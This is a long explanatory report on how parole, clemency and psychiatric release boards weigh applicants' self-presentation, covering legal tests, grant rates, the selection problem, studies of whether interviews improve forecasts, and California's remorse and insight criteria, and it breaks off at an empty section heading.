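# How parole, clemency and psychiatric release boards judge people who have reason to persuade them

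## What release boards decide and what they hear

Parole, clemency and psychiatric review are ways for a state to free someone it has lawfully confined. A parole board decides whether a prisoner may serve the rest of a sentence in the community under supervision. A clemency authority, usually a head of state or a governor, may shorten or cancel a sentence. A psychiatric review board or tribunal decides whether a patient legally committed to hospital, often after an act of violence, must stay there. In this report, "release board" means any of these bodies and "applicant" means the person whose freedom is at stake, whatever the local term.

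A release board has to predict what an applicant will do, and much of what it hears comes from the applicant, who gains by being believed. Lawyers, criminologists and forensic psychologists have studied how much the applicant's self-presentation (what he says and how he behaves in front of assessors, sincere or not) influences the decision, and whether it makes the decision more or less accurate.

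### Who sits, and under what test

American parole boards consist mostly of political appointees. In *Parole in Perspective*, a two-part survey for the Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns against mass incarceration, Wang (2025) reviewed the statutes of 35 states where boards still have discretion over release. The governor is involved in appointing board members in 34 of them. Alabama's board has three members and California's has 21. Seventeen states list a law enforcement background as a qualification, and none reserves a seat for a former prisoner.

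Wang found that in 24 of the 35 states, the legal test is roughly whether there is a reasonable probability that the applicant will obey the law. An applicant who meets it may still be refused, because all 35 boards must also consider the seriousness of the crime, the criminal record or both. Six of them may ask whether release would make the crime look less serious, so they can refuse someone they believe to be harmless. The US Supreme Court held in *Greenholtz v. Inmates* (1979) that a prisoner has no constitutional right to release before his sentence ends. A state can create a limited claim to release through the wording of its law, as Nebraska did with a statute saying that the board "shall" order release unless it finds one of the listed reasons to refuse. Wang counts ten states with some presumption in favour of parole, though in most of them it applies only to certain offences.

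The Parole Board for England and Wales is closer to a court. Its 385 members include judges, psychiatrists and psychologists, according to its *Our strategy for 2025-2028* (2025). The Secretary of State for Justice refers prisoners to the board; they do not apply themselves. If the panel is satisfied that protecting the public no longer requires confinement, it directs release and the minister must comply, so a prisoner who meets this statutory test has something close to a right to release. Canada's board may grant parole if the applicant would not present an undue risk to society before his sentence ends and release would help protect society by easing his return to it.

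Psychiatric boards often have less discretion to refuse release. An English mental health tribunal consists of a judge, a psychiatrist and a specialist lay member. It must discharge the patient unless it is satisfied that he still has a disorder that warrants detention in hospital and that he needs treatment there for his own health or safety or to protect others. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Winko v. British Columbia* (1999) that a review board must give an absolute discharge to a person found not criminally responsible unless it finds that he is a significant threat to public safety. The US Supreme Court held in *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992) that a state may not keep someone acquitted by reason of insanity in hospital merely because he is dangerous, once he is no longer mentally ill.

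Clemency is at the other extreme. In *Connecticut Board of Pardons v. Dumschat* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that a life prisoner was not entitled to a shorter sentence, even though the board had shortened the sentences of most prisoners in his position. Many clemency bodies only advise. The Parole Board of Canada has exclusive authority over parole but makes recommendations on clemency (*Annual Report to Parliament on the Access to Information Act 2024-2025*).

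### One case, from file to decision

A man serving six years for robbery in Canada becomes eligible for full parole after a third of his sentence, at two years, according to the definitions in the Parole Board of Canada's *Performance Monitoring Report Summary 2024-25* (2026). He can seek day parole six months before that, and would normally sleep at a halfway house while on it. Even if the board refuses parole, he is released under supervision at four years unless it orders his detention. The board's parole decisions therefore concern a period of two and a half years. A man serving life has no such release date, and a board that keeps refusing him parole may hold him until he dies.

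A prisoner in Canada applies for day parole, but the full parole review comes up automatically. According to a Government of Canada evaluation of case management, his parole officer then completes the paperwork and sends it to the board, whose members read it and either hold a hearing or decide from the file alone.

The file opens with his criminal record and the court's account of the robbery, neither of which he can now change. Prison records cover his disciplinary offences, his work, and the programmes he finished or dropped. The parole officer adds an assessment and a recommendation, and there may be a psychologist's report on his risk. Victims can submit a statement or present it in person, though few do the latter. The Parole Board of Canada recorded victim presentations at 238 hearings in 2024-25, out of the 6,058 counted in its *Performance Results 2024-25* (2025). He gives his own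 account in his release plan and again when the board members question him about the robbery, what led to it, what has changed, and where he will live.

His account also appears elsewhere in the file, because psychologists and parole officers interview him and include some of what he tells them in their reports. When a favourable report agrees with a good hearing, both may therefore rest on his own account.

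After the hearing, the members decide and give written reasons. Someone they refuse can appeal, but the board's Appeal Division affirmed 83.2% of the decisions it reviewed in 2024-25.

### How often boards say yes

Grant rates differ enormously, and so do the ways of counting them. In the table, the figures for Wyoming and South Carolina come from Wang's survey, and the rest are official.

| Board and period | Share released | Counted against |
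|---|---|---|
| Wyoming, latest year | 76% | Hearings |
| South Carolina, 2024 | 4% | Hearings |
| California, 2025 | 24% | Hearings that ended in a grant or denial |
| Alabama, October 2025 to June 2026 | 21% | Parole decisions |
| England and Wales, 2024/25 | 23% | Releases plus refusals, on paper or after a hearing |
| Canada, federal day parole, 2024-25 | 76.9% | Day parole decisions |
| Canada, federal full parole, 2024-25 | 30.6% | Full parole decisions |

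The percentage for England and Wales is calculated from the 3,872 releases and 12,790 refusals in *The Parole Board for England & Wales Annual Report 2024/25*. It is consistent with *Prison Accommodation*, a written answer to Parliament in which Levitt (2025), a justice minister, said that around one case in four has ended in release since 2021.

California's parole grant rate depends on which cases are counted. Wang reports that the state held over 6,000 hearings in 2024 and granted parole in about one in five. The California Board of Parole Hearings' *2025 Report of Significant Events* (2026) gives a 2024 rate of 31%, probably because it leaves out applicants who waived their hearing or conceded beforehand that they were unsuitable. Adding those 2,503 people to the 3,764 whose cases the board decided lowers the rate to 18%. In 2025 such cases made up 35% of all scheduled hearings, so the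 people who appear are a self-selected group.

Grant rates also change over time within a single state. Alabama's parole grant rate fell from 55% in the 2017 fiscal year to 8% in 2023, according to the Alabama Bureau of Pardons and Paroles' *June 2026 Monthly Statistical Report* (2026). A fall of that size is hard to attribute to anything applicants did in front of the board, and Alabama is one of three states, with Georgia and Texas, where Wang found that applicants cannot attend a hearing.

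Elsewhere the applicant usually faces somebody, increasingly by video. Twenty-eight of the 35 American boards allow some face-to-face hearing, but 11 of them use video most or all of the time. The Canadian board held 80% of its hearings virtually in 2024-25, and the English board now holds 96% online, up from less than 1% ten years ago. Wang argues that video is worse for conveying emotion and building trust. It is unclear whether that changes decisions. Participants quoted in the Parole Board for England and Wales' *Parole Board Research Conference Summary Report* asked for research comparing the outcomes of remote and in-person hearings.

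### Why the applicant's word is hard to weigh

The applicant knows more than anyone else about what he intends to do, whether he still wants to drink, and whom he means to see when he gets out. He also has the strongest motive to misstate it. A board that ignores his account loses information it can't get elsewhere, but relying on it means trusting someone with a stake in the decision.

A statement is evidence of low risk only to the extent that people who would reoffend are less likely to make it than people who would not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one applicant in ten would reoffend, and that 95% of those who would, and 99% of those who would not, tell the board they are sorry. An apology then lowers the estimated risk from 10% to about 9.6%, while failing to apologise raises it to about 36%, so every applicant has a reason to apologise. Once applicants know what a board wants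 to hear (in California, for instance, signs of remorse and insight into the crime), saying it generally proves little, but leaving it out hurts their chances.

Some evidence is harder to produce on demand. An applicant needs ten years to build a ten-year record without disciplinary offences, though he may have kept it clean because he wanted parole. His admission of something damaging, such as a recent relapse into drug use, is more credible than a boast because he had a reason to hide it. Even a sincere applicant can be wrong about what he will do after release. He may fully intend to stay sober but have no idea how he will behave after a month without work.

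### Two ways to be wrong

A board can release someone who goes on to do harm, or it can hold someone who would have done none. The first mistake becomes known because there is a victim and usually a trial, but the second stays hidden because nobody can observe what the person would have done outside. The person held may insist that they were safe to release, but a dangerous person would insist on it too.

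Published statistics have the same gap. The English board states in its annual report for 2024/25 that fewer than 0.5% of its release decisions led to a conviction for a serious further offence, and in the April 2026 update of its strategy it gives the figure as 0.7% or below. There can be no corresponding figure for the 12,790 prisoners it refused in 2024/25, because it did not release them. In the American states with data for 2024, Wang counted 113,553 people who had a hearing and did not get parole. She writes that most parole applicants pose no risk to the community. That may be true, but good results among the people boards released cannot establish it for those they refused.

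This puts pressure on boards to refuse release. When a parolee commits a notorious crime, Wang notes, people call for more law enforcement officers on the board to make it more cautious. In England, the Victims and Prisoners Act 2024 introduced a power for a minister to send certain decisions on the most serious offenders to the High Court. According to *Latest parole board budget and activity* (Webster, 2025), the power applies when the board has decided to release. Prisoners also have a remedy, since either side can ask the English board to reconsider a decision as irrational or unfair, but refusing release is still the obvious way for a member to avoid public blame.

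### Measuring whether a forecast was right

The *base rate* is the share of a group that would reoffend. Of 6,220 life-sentence prisoners whom the California board released between mid-2011 and mid-2020, 166 (2.7%) had a new conviction of any kind within three years, and 30 (0.5%) had one for a felony against a person. With a base rate that low, even a gifted assessor would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose he could identify 80% of the people who would commit such a felony while wrongly flagging only 10% of the rest. He would flag 24 of the 30, along with 619 people who would not have committed one. Whether preventing 24 crimes would justify 619 needless refusals is a question of values, which better interviewing would not settle.

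Base rates in small groups vary widely from year to year. The Oregon Board of Parole and Post-Prison Supervision (2025) tracks new felonies among a narrow class of released prisoners, and its yearly figure went from 15% to 0%, then to 24%, 21% and 11.8%. A single year's figure is therefore not enough to show that policy changed.

California's 0.5% covers only people the board had approved, and the rate among everyone it considered is presumably higher. Outcomes are visible only for people who are released, so wrongful refusals stay hidden and measured accuracy is distorted. This is known as the *selection problem*. In 2025 the California board granted parole at 53% of hearings for applicants with a low risk rating and at 1% for those with a high one, so almost nobody with a high rating gets the chance to prove it wrong. Ratings among released people are also bunched at the lower end, which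 tends to make any rating look less useful in a follow-up study than it would across all applicants.

Fixed sentences make it partly possible to check a board's refusals, because the people it refuses are eventually released. The Canadian board reports that prisoners held to the last day of their sentence were four times as likely to return on a new federal sentence as those who completed theirs on full parole, and ten times as likely to return for a violent offence. This suggests that the board can tell who is more likely to reoffend, but the comparison exaggerates how well, because the parole group excludes people who failed on parole and went back to prison.

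Studies of forecasting mainly report accuracy as a *correlation* or an *area under the curve* (AUC). A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. If an interviewer calls 100 applicants risky and 100 safe, and 60 of the first group and 40 of the second reoffend, the correlation between his verdict and the outcome is 0.20. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. If two reoffenders scored 8 and 4, and three non-reoffenders scored 6, 3 and 2, the reoffender has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Because the AUC measures only ranking, a tool with a high AUC can still be wrong about most of the people it flags when few people reoffend.

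Forecasts draw on both static and dynamic factors. *Static factors* are those the applicant cannot change, such as his age at first conviction. *Dynamic factors*, such as his drinking or his attitude to violence, can change, and assessors often learn of the change from him. An *actuarial tool* adds up fixed items by a fixed rule and estimates risk from the outcomes of earlier cases. In *structured professional judgement*, a clinician rates a set list of factors and then forms an overall view without a formula. California's psychologists use this method to rate risk as low, moderate or high. Clinicians also look for *psychopathy*, a pattern of traits that bears directly on persuasion because it includes charm and manipulation, along with lack of remorse and antisocial conduct. Assessors usually score it with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), based partly on an interview with the applicant.

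## Follow-up studies: does interviewing the applicant improve the forecast?

To test whether an interview helps, a researcher needs two forecasts of the same applicant by the same assessor, one from the file alone and one after meeting him, and a record of how he behaved after release. Ruback and Hopper (1986), in *Decision Making by Parole Interviewers*, collected all three. In 1982 four interviewers, three men and a woman, judged how likely each of 103 applicants was to complete parole successfully, both before and after the interview. They also rated how honest the applicant had been. The researchers taped 45 of the interviews and had an observer sit in on ten to check reliability. Thirty-two months later they checked the case files to see who had broken prison rules and who had violated parole seriously enough to lose it.

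The interviewers changed their forecasts significantly in response to what they heard. Their ratings of honesty depended on how much the applicant volunteered, how polite he was, how much he fidgeted and how severe his crime had been. The crime was already in the file, so an interviewer who thought a man less honest because of it was counting it twice. An applicant can easily fake politeness, and an honest one may well fidget when his freedom is at stake.

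Forty-seven of the 103 got parole. Among them, the interviewers predicted failures less accurately after the interview than before it. Ruback and Hopper concluded that the interviews did not improve accuracy and may have lowered it. They were right to be cautious with so few cases. If a quarter of the 47 failed, or about a dozen people, changing the forecast for three of them would move the share of failures correctly predicted by 25 percentage points.

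The selection problem also distorts the comparison, probably by understating the accuracy of the second forecast more than that of the first. Suppose the interview exposes ten bad risks who looked safe on file, and the board refuses all ten. They never enter the follow-up, so these correct judgments don't count toward the second forecast's accuracy. If the interviewer's changes to the other forecasts were mostly noise, interviewing will appear to have reduced accuracy, even though it kept ten bad risks in prison. Nobody can tell from 47 parolees how far this happened. A better test would follow a board that released nearly everyone, including the people its interviewers had doubts about.

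### Pennsylvania, where almost everyone got out

Pennsylvania in the late 1970s was close to that. Carroll, Wiener and colleagues (1982), in *Evaluation, Diagnosis, and Prediction in Parole Decision Making*, studied 1,035 applicants whom the state's parole board interviewed between October 1977 and May 1978. A judge had set each applicant's minimum and maximum term, and the interview took place shortly before the minimum ended. Prison staff had already made a recommendation, and a case analyst employed by the board had summarised the file and made a second recommendation. One of the five board members then interviewed the applicant and immediately filled in a questionnaire of more than 70 items. Interviewers spent only five to ten minutes reading a typical file, so they had to rely heavily on the analyst's summary.

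In practice the interviewer decided the case. The other members usually signed the folder as it went from desk to desk, and in 743 cases with a final decision they changed the interviewer's recommendation once. The board granted parole in 84.7% of those cases.

The analyst's recommendation, made before the interview, on its own had a correlation of 0.71 with that decision. Adding the interviewer's ratings of prison discipline and of the applicant's prospects under supervision raised the figure to 0.83. The interviewer made both ratings after the interview, but discipline was largely a matter of record, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the interview. The strong correlation with the analyst's recommendation doesn't prove that interviewers deferred to it, since the analyst and the interviewers may have been reacting to the same information in the file. But an earlier experiment by Carroll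 suggests that the analyst had some influence. He varied only whether the analyst's comments called a case a good or a poor risk, and the interviewers' recommendations changed accordingly.

The applicant's credibility in the interview was the only questionnaire item that directly measured the interview itself. It had no separate effect on the decision after the other ratings were taken into account, but it was linked to two of the forecasts behind the decision, the risk of future crime and the prospects under supervision. Little in the file predicted who would seem credible, which suggests that interviewers were picking up something that wasn't in the file. Carroll and colleagues also cite earlier work by Ruback, also in Pennsylvania, in which honesty ratings predicted how recommendations changed between the start and end of the interview.

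In the first 272 questionnaires, interviewers also explained in their own words why the applicant had committed his crime, and the researchers sorted the causes into personality, drugs, alcohol, money and environment. Applicants got better forecasts when the interviewer attributed the crime to money or environment, even after the researchers controlled for the type of crime, criminal record and prison discipline. A man who convinced the interviewer that he had robbed a shop because he lost his job therefore probably improved his forecast.

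Carroll and colleagues then followed 838 people for a year after they were paroled within the state. In that time 10.5% were convicted of a new crime, and the board counted 25.5% as failures, mostly because they had gone back to prison or absconded. The researchers tested whether seven judgements, including the interviewers' forecasts and the recommendations of the analyst and the prison, predicted four outcomes (failure, new crime, breach of parole conditions and absconding). No judgement significantly predicted any outcome, and the largest correlation was 0.06.

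With 838 people, even a correlation of about 0.07 would have counted as significant, so sample size can't explain this result. Selection explains less here than it might elsewhere, because most of the people refused at first got parole at a later hearing. By early 1980, only 42 of the 946 people whose cases the researchers tracked had not received it. The follow-up still lost 34% of the applicants rated as having poor prospects, compared with 10% of the others, but the two-thirds who remained were enough for a strong forecast to show up.

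The high grant rate is a better objection, because correlations tend to be small when nearly everyone gets the same mark, and more than 85% of applicants received favourable ratings. Suppose an interviewer rates one parolee in ten as a poor risk, and a quarter of all parolees fail. A correlation of 0.06 would then mean that about 33% of the poor risks failed, against 24% of the others. A board might care about that difference, but a study of 838 people could not reliably distinguish it from chance. The Pennsylvania result is therefore better evidence that the interviewers did not forecast well than that their ratings were useless.

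The forecasts may be better than they look for two further reasons. Parole officers may have given the worst risks closer supervision and more treatment, so that fewer of them failed. Some crimes also go undetected, which makes any link between forecast and conduct harder to see. Carroll and colleagues raise both possibilities but note that research at the time gave little support to the idea that treatment was cancelling out the differences.

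The interviewers did better on one question, which was how serious a new crime would be. Among the 88 parolees convicted of new crimes, the interviewers' ratings of assaultive potential correlated at 0.27 with the seriousness of the crime. This is weak evidence for interviewing, because much of what the interviewers knew about assaultiveness came from past assaults and weapons offences, which were in the file. A history of heroin use predicted seriousness better, with a correlation of 0.45.

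One likely reason the other forecasts were so poor is that interviewers put great weight on discipline in prison. People who broke minor prison rules were more likely to break the conditions of their parole, but they were no more likely to be convicted of a new crime. The researchers add that discipline may also have affected the forecasts indirectly, because an interviewer who had already decided to refuse a troublesome prisoner might rate his prospects as poor to match that decision.

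A statistical formula did slightly better than the interviewers. The best predictors of a new conviction were alcohol problems, youth and an original conviction for a property crime, but together they had a correlation of only 0.18 with the outcome. The formula classified no more cases correctly than someone who assumed that every parolee would stay out of trouble. Even 0.18 is probably too high, because the researchers fitted and tested the formula on the same people. The Salient Factor Score, a federal risk scale of the period, had a correlation of about 0.3. Much of the interviewers' failure may therefore reflect how hard it is to predict a parolee's behaviour over a year from what anyone knew about him.

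Carroll and colleagues tested seven judgements against outcomes, but credibility, where the interview matters most, was not among them. They therefore do not report whether applicants who seemed believable went on to behave better. The interviewers also made no forecast before the meeting, so the study can show that their forecasts after it were poor, but not that the interview made them worse.

### How a conversation can make a forecast worse

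Interviewing someone can make predictions about him less accurate, even though the assessor could ignore whatever doesn't help. In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) investigated why people don't ignore it. They had participants predict college students' grades, some after an unstructured interview, in which the interviewer asks whatever he likes. Participants who interviewed the student and saw his past grades made worse predictions than those who relied on the past grades alone.

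Interviews can make forecasts worse partly because of *dilution*, the tendency of irrelevant information to weaken the effect of useful information. Suppose an applicant has a 30% chance of reoffending, judging by the records of similar men. He talks warmly about his garden, and the interviewer lowers the estimate to 20%. If gardening has no bearing on whether such men reoffend, the new estimate is less accurate than the old one.

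The other part is what Dana and colleagues call *sensemaking*, the ability to fit almost any answer into a coherent story. To test it, they had some students answer the interviewer's questions at random. The interviewers still made sense of the answers and, on average, felt they had got to know these students slightly better than other interviewers felt they knew students who answered honestly. Watching a random interview instead of conducting one did little to help. The researchers also explained the experiment to another group and asked what information they would want for making predictions. People in this group preferred even a random interview to none.

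This helps explain why experienced interviewers can sincerely believe that they learn a great deal from meeting an applicant. If random answers also make interviewers feel that they understand someone, that feeling is poor evidence that they do. Experience on a parole board may do little to correct the error, because interviewers never find out what the people they refused would have done if released.

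It is hard to generalise from students to release boards, though. Past grades predict future grades well, so adding an interview could dilute a good forecast. Pennsylvania's interviewers had no comparably good predictor, and an interview can't do much harm to a forecast that is already close to guesswork. The students being interviewed also had nothing like an applicant's motive to impress, so the experiment was a mild test in that respect. The participants were amateurs, but professionals may not be immune. A later study by Kausel and his collaborators (2016) examined overconfidence among managers who saw ratings from unstructured interviews as well as scores on standardised tests. According to Scientific American, the managers had to pick the better of two candidates, using profiles based on real airline employees.

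Any practical lesson from these experiments applies mainly to free-form conversation. It applies less when an interviewer asks about checkable facts, such as whether a job offer exists, because he can verify the answers later whether or not he likes the applicant.

### The English interviews and why they ended

In England and Wales during the 1990s, the board member who interviewed a prisoner had no vote on his case. The interviewer wrote a report, which a panel of other members read with the rest of the file. Dobry, then a full-time board member, described this system in *Independents and the Parole Board* (2002). Members carried out about 5,500 interviews a year. They checked that the file was accurate, asked about points that might help the panel assess risk, and gave the prisoner a chance to put his side. Because the panel only read about the prisoner, his politeness or fidgeting should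 have counted for less.

Hood and Shute (2000), in *Parole System at Work*, devoted a chapter of their Home Office study to the use and value of these reports. By Dobry's account, they argued that the reports changed very few panel decisions. They accepted that a prisoner with no oral hearing needed some way to speak for himself, but questioned whether board members had to do such slow and expensive work. Dobry thought well of the interviews, so she had no obvious reason to understate the reports' effect. But a small effect on decisions doesn't show whether the reports improved accuracy, because the few changes they led to may all have been right, or no better than chance.

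In *Parole Decision-Making*, a shorter account of the same research, Hood and Shute (2000) reported a larger problem with the forecasts themselves. When asked to estimate the risk of reconviction, board members often gave answers much higher than the actual risk. Half of the prisoners in the sample had a low risk of reconviction for a serious offence during the parole period, but the board refused parole to half of these low-risk prisoners, about a quarter of the whole sample.

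A board member may know things about an individual that a statistical estimate leaves out. That knowledge should raise the estimate for some prisoners and lower it for others, so across many cases the estimates should come out about right. Members whose estimates are too high on average are misjudging how common reoffending is, and skill at reading individuals doesn't make up for that. Hood and Shute concluded that the board could release substantially more people without increasing the proportion reconvicted of a serious offence on parole. Under the system introduced by the Criminal Justice Act 1991, the share of prisoners paroled at some point in their sentence had fallen from 70% to 48%.

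Panels did release more people over the next few years. The Parole Board (2003) reported that its grant rate for prisoners with fixed sentences rose from 46% in 2000/01 to 53% in 2002/03. The share of parolees recalled for a further offence rose from 3.0% in 2001/02 to 5.8% the following year. The board's chairman thought closer monitoring by the police and probation services might explain the increase, but he also wondered whether the board had become less cautious than it should be. The recall figures count any further offence, while Hood and Shute's claim concerned serious ones, so the figures neither confirm nor refute it.

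He also pointed out that 25.5% of prisoners who did not get parole reoffended. This large gap suggests that panels could tell better risks from worse ones, much as the Canadian figures do. But it isn't particular evidence for the interviews, because panels also had the criminal record and the probation officer's recommendation, which Hood and Shute found very strongly influenced the outcome.

By then the government was considering whether to end the interviews, and the Parole Board called the idea "misguided and plain wrong". The chairman argued that a prisoner should be able to respond to the contents of his file in front of an independent listener. He added that interviewers tracked down missing papers, without which panels had to postpone decisions while the prisoner stayed in jail at a cost of £3,000 a month. He also said that the reports highlighted risk issues for the panel, but he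 offered no evidence that they helped panels predict reoffending better.

The board lost the argument, and the government ended the interviews for prisoners with fixed sentences, which saved £750,000 a year. Panels got a redesigned file that included a new standardised assessment of the offender. Goggins (2004), a Home Office minister, announced in a written statement to Parliament that from May 2004 the board would also have to take account of an actuarial risk score where one was available. Because the government added this information as well as ending the interviews, a simple comparison of reoffending before and after could not isolate the effect of the interviews.

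### Decisions on file and decisions after a hearing

As these interviews disappeared, the English board was meeting more prisoners face to face, at oral hearings before the people who would decide their cases. It considered 495 cases this way in 2002-03 and conducted 8,531 oral hearings in 2024-25. Court rulings drove much of the growth. A European Court of Human Rights judgment in 2002 gave many prisoners serving life for murder a right to be heard, and a UK Supreme Court judgment in 2013 extended hearings to more prisoners. Those rulings were about prisoners' rights, which can justify a hearing even if it doesn't improve the forecast.

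Hearings may also expose a decision to influences that have nothing to do with the applicant. The best-known evidence comes from Israel, where Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) found that judges granted about 65% of parole requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65% again after a meal break. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) replied that the order of cases would produce a drop even without the hunger or tiredness that many readers blamed. Boards tried to finish one prison's cases before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, usually came last. Danziger and his colleagues answered that the pattern survived when they controlled for legal representation. Glöckner (2016) used simulations to show that part of the drop could arise if judges avoided starting long cases just before a break, since favourable rulings take longer.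 The size of any true effect is therefore in doubt, and because Danziger's study did not follow the prisoners after release, it can't show whether judges were more accurate early in a session.

Very little of the gap between parole results at hearings and on paper can be credited to how applicants perform in person. According to the Prison Service Journal's *50 Years of the Parole System for England and Wales* (2018), 65% of prisoners at oral hearings in 2016/17 were either released or recommended for a move to an open prison. At around the same time, paper reviews of prisoners recalled during a fixed sentence led to release in only 3.8% of cases. The 65% includes the open prison recommendations, and most prisoners at hearings were serving a different kind of sentence from the recalled prisoners. A panel may also send a promising case to a hearing instead of deciding it on paper, which leaves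 the weaker cases among the paper decisions.

*Understanding parole success following release from prison in England and Wales (2011-2021)* (McSweeney, 2025) follows people for up to ten years after release and examines which factors were associated with success. Researchers could use records like these to make a better comparison, matching prisoners released after a paper review with similar prisoners released after a hearing. The comparison would still leave out everyone the board refused, and researchers would have to assume that the two groups did not differ in unrecorded ways.

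A randomised trial would avoid the second difficulty, but no board appears to have run one, and in England the law would now make it hard to deny a prisoner a hearing for the sake of research. Boards could more easily repeat Ruback and Hopper's study on a larger scale, by having every member write down a forecast before and after each hearing. Newer evidence is needed because the American interviews took place more than forty years ago and many boards now have a risk score. A good score might steady an interviewer's judgement, but the forecast would also lose more accuracy if a persuasive conversation led the interviewer to discount the score.

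## How boards recognise remorse and insight: hearings, transcripts and interviews with board members

Pennsylvania's interviewers rated how credible an applicant seemed, but we can't tell from the ratings why they found some apologies more convincing than others. California offers better evidence, because its board keeps transcripts of hearings, researchers have sat in on some of them, and board members have explained to outsiders how they decide whether a prisoner is sorry. Most of this research doesn't follow prisoners after the decision, so it can show what board members look for, but not whether the people they believe go on to behave better.

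### How insight became a legal test

California's parole regulations count "signs of remorse" in favour of releasing a life prisoner. *Remorse* is distress at having wronged someone, together with acceptance of responsibility and a wish to repair the harm. Under the regulations, a prisoner can show it, for example, by trying to repair the damage or relieve the victim's suffering, or by indicating that he understands how serious the crime was. *Remorse in Parole Hearings* (Bronnimann, 2020) reports that most states do not name remorse as a criterion, though their boards may still give it great weight. California's regulations do not list *insight*, the applicant's understanding of why he offended, but three state Supreme Court cases made it central to parole decisions.

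In *In re Rosenkrantz* (2002), the court held that judges could review parole decisions, but only to check that "some evidence" supported them. The test also applied to the governor, who can reverse the board's decision to parole a murderer. *The Perils of Parole Hearings* (Shammas, 2019) explains that governors typically met the test by pointing to how terrible the crime was, which is easy to do with a murder.

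In 2008, the California Supreme Court ruled in *In re Lawrence* that the gravity of Sandra Davis Lawrence's crime was not enough to justify Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger's decision to block her release. There had to be a connection between the old crime and present danger, which a lack of insight or remorse could supply. In *In re Shaputis*, decided the same day, the court upheld the governor's refusal to release a man who had killed his wife and still called the shooting an accident. When Shaputis's case returned in 2011, the court held that the regulations already covered insight, because they required the board to consider a prisoner's remorse and his attitude to the crime. The court acknowledged that there was "no special formula" for expressing insight, which left board members to recognise it for themselves.

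*How parole boards judge remorse* (Young and Chimowitz, 2022) cites figures from the legal scholar Keith Wattley showing that the governor gave lack of insight as a reason in 12% of his reversals before *Shaputis* and in 78% the following year. The governor's office probably replaced a reason the court had rejected with one the court had just approved, since prisoners' insight is unlikely to have declined so much in a year.

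The percentages describe the reasons for reversals, not their number, and releases rose despite the new emphasis on insight. By Shammas's account, Schwarzenegger reversed about 75% of the board's grants between 2003 and 2010. His successor, Jerry Brown, reversed about 20% of those for murderers. In 2014 the board granted parole to 902 life prisoners, compared with 750 released between 1978 and 2001. Insight was a central criterion under both governors, so it alone cannot explain how often they reversed grants.

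A state appeal court held in *In re Ryner* (2011) that a lack of insight justifies refusing release only if it rationally indicates that the prisoner is dangerous now. Without that limit, a board could refuse whomever it liked, because almost anyone can be accused of understanding some part of his past too little. But the limit may not restrain boards much. Bronnimann points out that a board member can link a lack of remorse to current danger by reasoning that someone without remorse has not examined the behaviour behind his crime and so may repeat it.

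### What California's commissioners take for remorse

Young and Chimowitz interviewed 25 of the people who conduct these hearings, about a third of the state's total. Ten were commissioners appointed by the governor and 15 were deputy commissioners, who are civil servants. One of each normally sits on a case. Most interviews lasted between 1 and 2.5 hours. The researchers drew their themes from what the commissioners said instead of asking them to rate a prepared list of cues, and four expectations stood out.

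Commissioners wanted the applicant to accept the official account of his crime. One applicant remembered firing a single shot, but the autopsy had found two bullets, and the commissioner concluded that he couldn't face what he had done. Commissioners also compared an applicant's story with what he had said at earlier hearings and treated changes as a sign that he lacked remorse, although memories of a night 20 years ago do change. Vagueness also counted against applicants. One man brought several job offers and a thick binder of achievements, probably including a four-year degree, but the panel refused him after he kept describing an exceptionally brutal killing as "bad judgment".

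They also expected him to find the cause of the crime in himself. He could mention drinking or anger, as long as he described it as a fault he had corrected. If he brought up poverty, bad company or the victim's behaviour, he seemed to be making excuses. Carroll and colleagues found nearly the reverse in Pennsylvania, where applicants got better forecasts when the interviewer attributed the crime to money or environment. The studies are not strictly comparable, since one concerns the interviewer's explanation and the other the applicant's. Still, an account that helped a man in one state in the 1970s might count against him in another a generation later, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that experienced assessors know insight when they hear it.

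Commissioners expected applicants to credit the prison system, especially its courses, with changing them. Few made allowances for prisons that offered hardly any courses. One who did expected prisoners to read about their problems and write book reports instead. Courses can matter for risk, since a man who killed while drunk has good reason to attend a programme on alcohol. But attendance depends partly on where the state houses him, so a thin record may mostly reflect what his prison offered.

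Finally, commissioners looked for someone who had adopted the prison's moral outlook. One man had committed a violent crime for his gang and entered prison with gang tattoos covering his right arm. When the panel asked whether he still associated with the gang, he pushed up his sleeve to show an enormous cross tattooed over them and said that his only affiliation now was his religion. Young, who was conducting the interview, took this as evidence that he had broken with the gang. The commissioner disagreed. "There is no right reason to do the wrong thing," he told her. "That's criminal thinking." He took the cross as proof that the man was unsuitable, because prison rules forbid tattoos.

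The cross tattoo suggests the man is less likely to commit violence for the gang again, because a member who was still loyal would have little reason to cover the gang's marks permanently where everyone on the yard can see. But it also suggests that he breaks rules when he thinks he has a good reason, and the commissioner decided the case on that basis. That makes sense only if breaking a minor prison rule predicts serious crime, and in Pennsylvania it predicted breaches of parole conditions but not new convictions. The commissioner may have had other grounds that he didn't mention. But a prisoner who heard about the case would learn to hide his tattoo, and the next panel would know less about him.

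Another applicant told the panel, as evidence of his progress, that he had talked a fellow prisoner out of a stabbing. He hadn't reported it because he was "not a rat", and the commissioner concluded that he was still a criminal. But informing on other prisoners can be dangerous, so his silence is weak evidence that he would ignore a crime outside.

Commissioners knew that applicants rehearse, so they asked unexpected questions. They disliked "buzzwords", and one compared a man's remorse to a dissertation he had memorised for two weeks. But they also disliked applicants who came unprepared. A deputy commissioner said that people should go over their statements again and again without sounding rehearsed. Another applicant, who kept looking at his notes, explained that he didn't speak well. The commissioner took the notes as a sign that someone had coached him, though a sincere man who speaks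 badly would need notes too.

Young and Chimowitz conclude that commissioners, because they can't read minds, judge whether the applicant sees the law and his punishment as the system does. That fits most of their examples, but it may be unfair to the commissioners. A man who says he shot his victim in the head to spare him further suffering is justifying the killing, and it isn't ideological to worry that he might justify another. Whether a killer knows his victim's name, or treats the panel as equals, has much less to do with how dangerous he is. The reasons commissioners give in interviews may also differ from their actual reasons.

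### What happens in the hearing room

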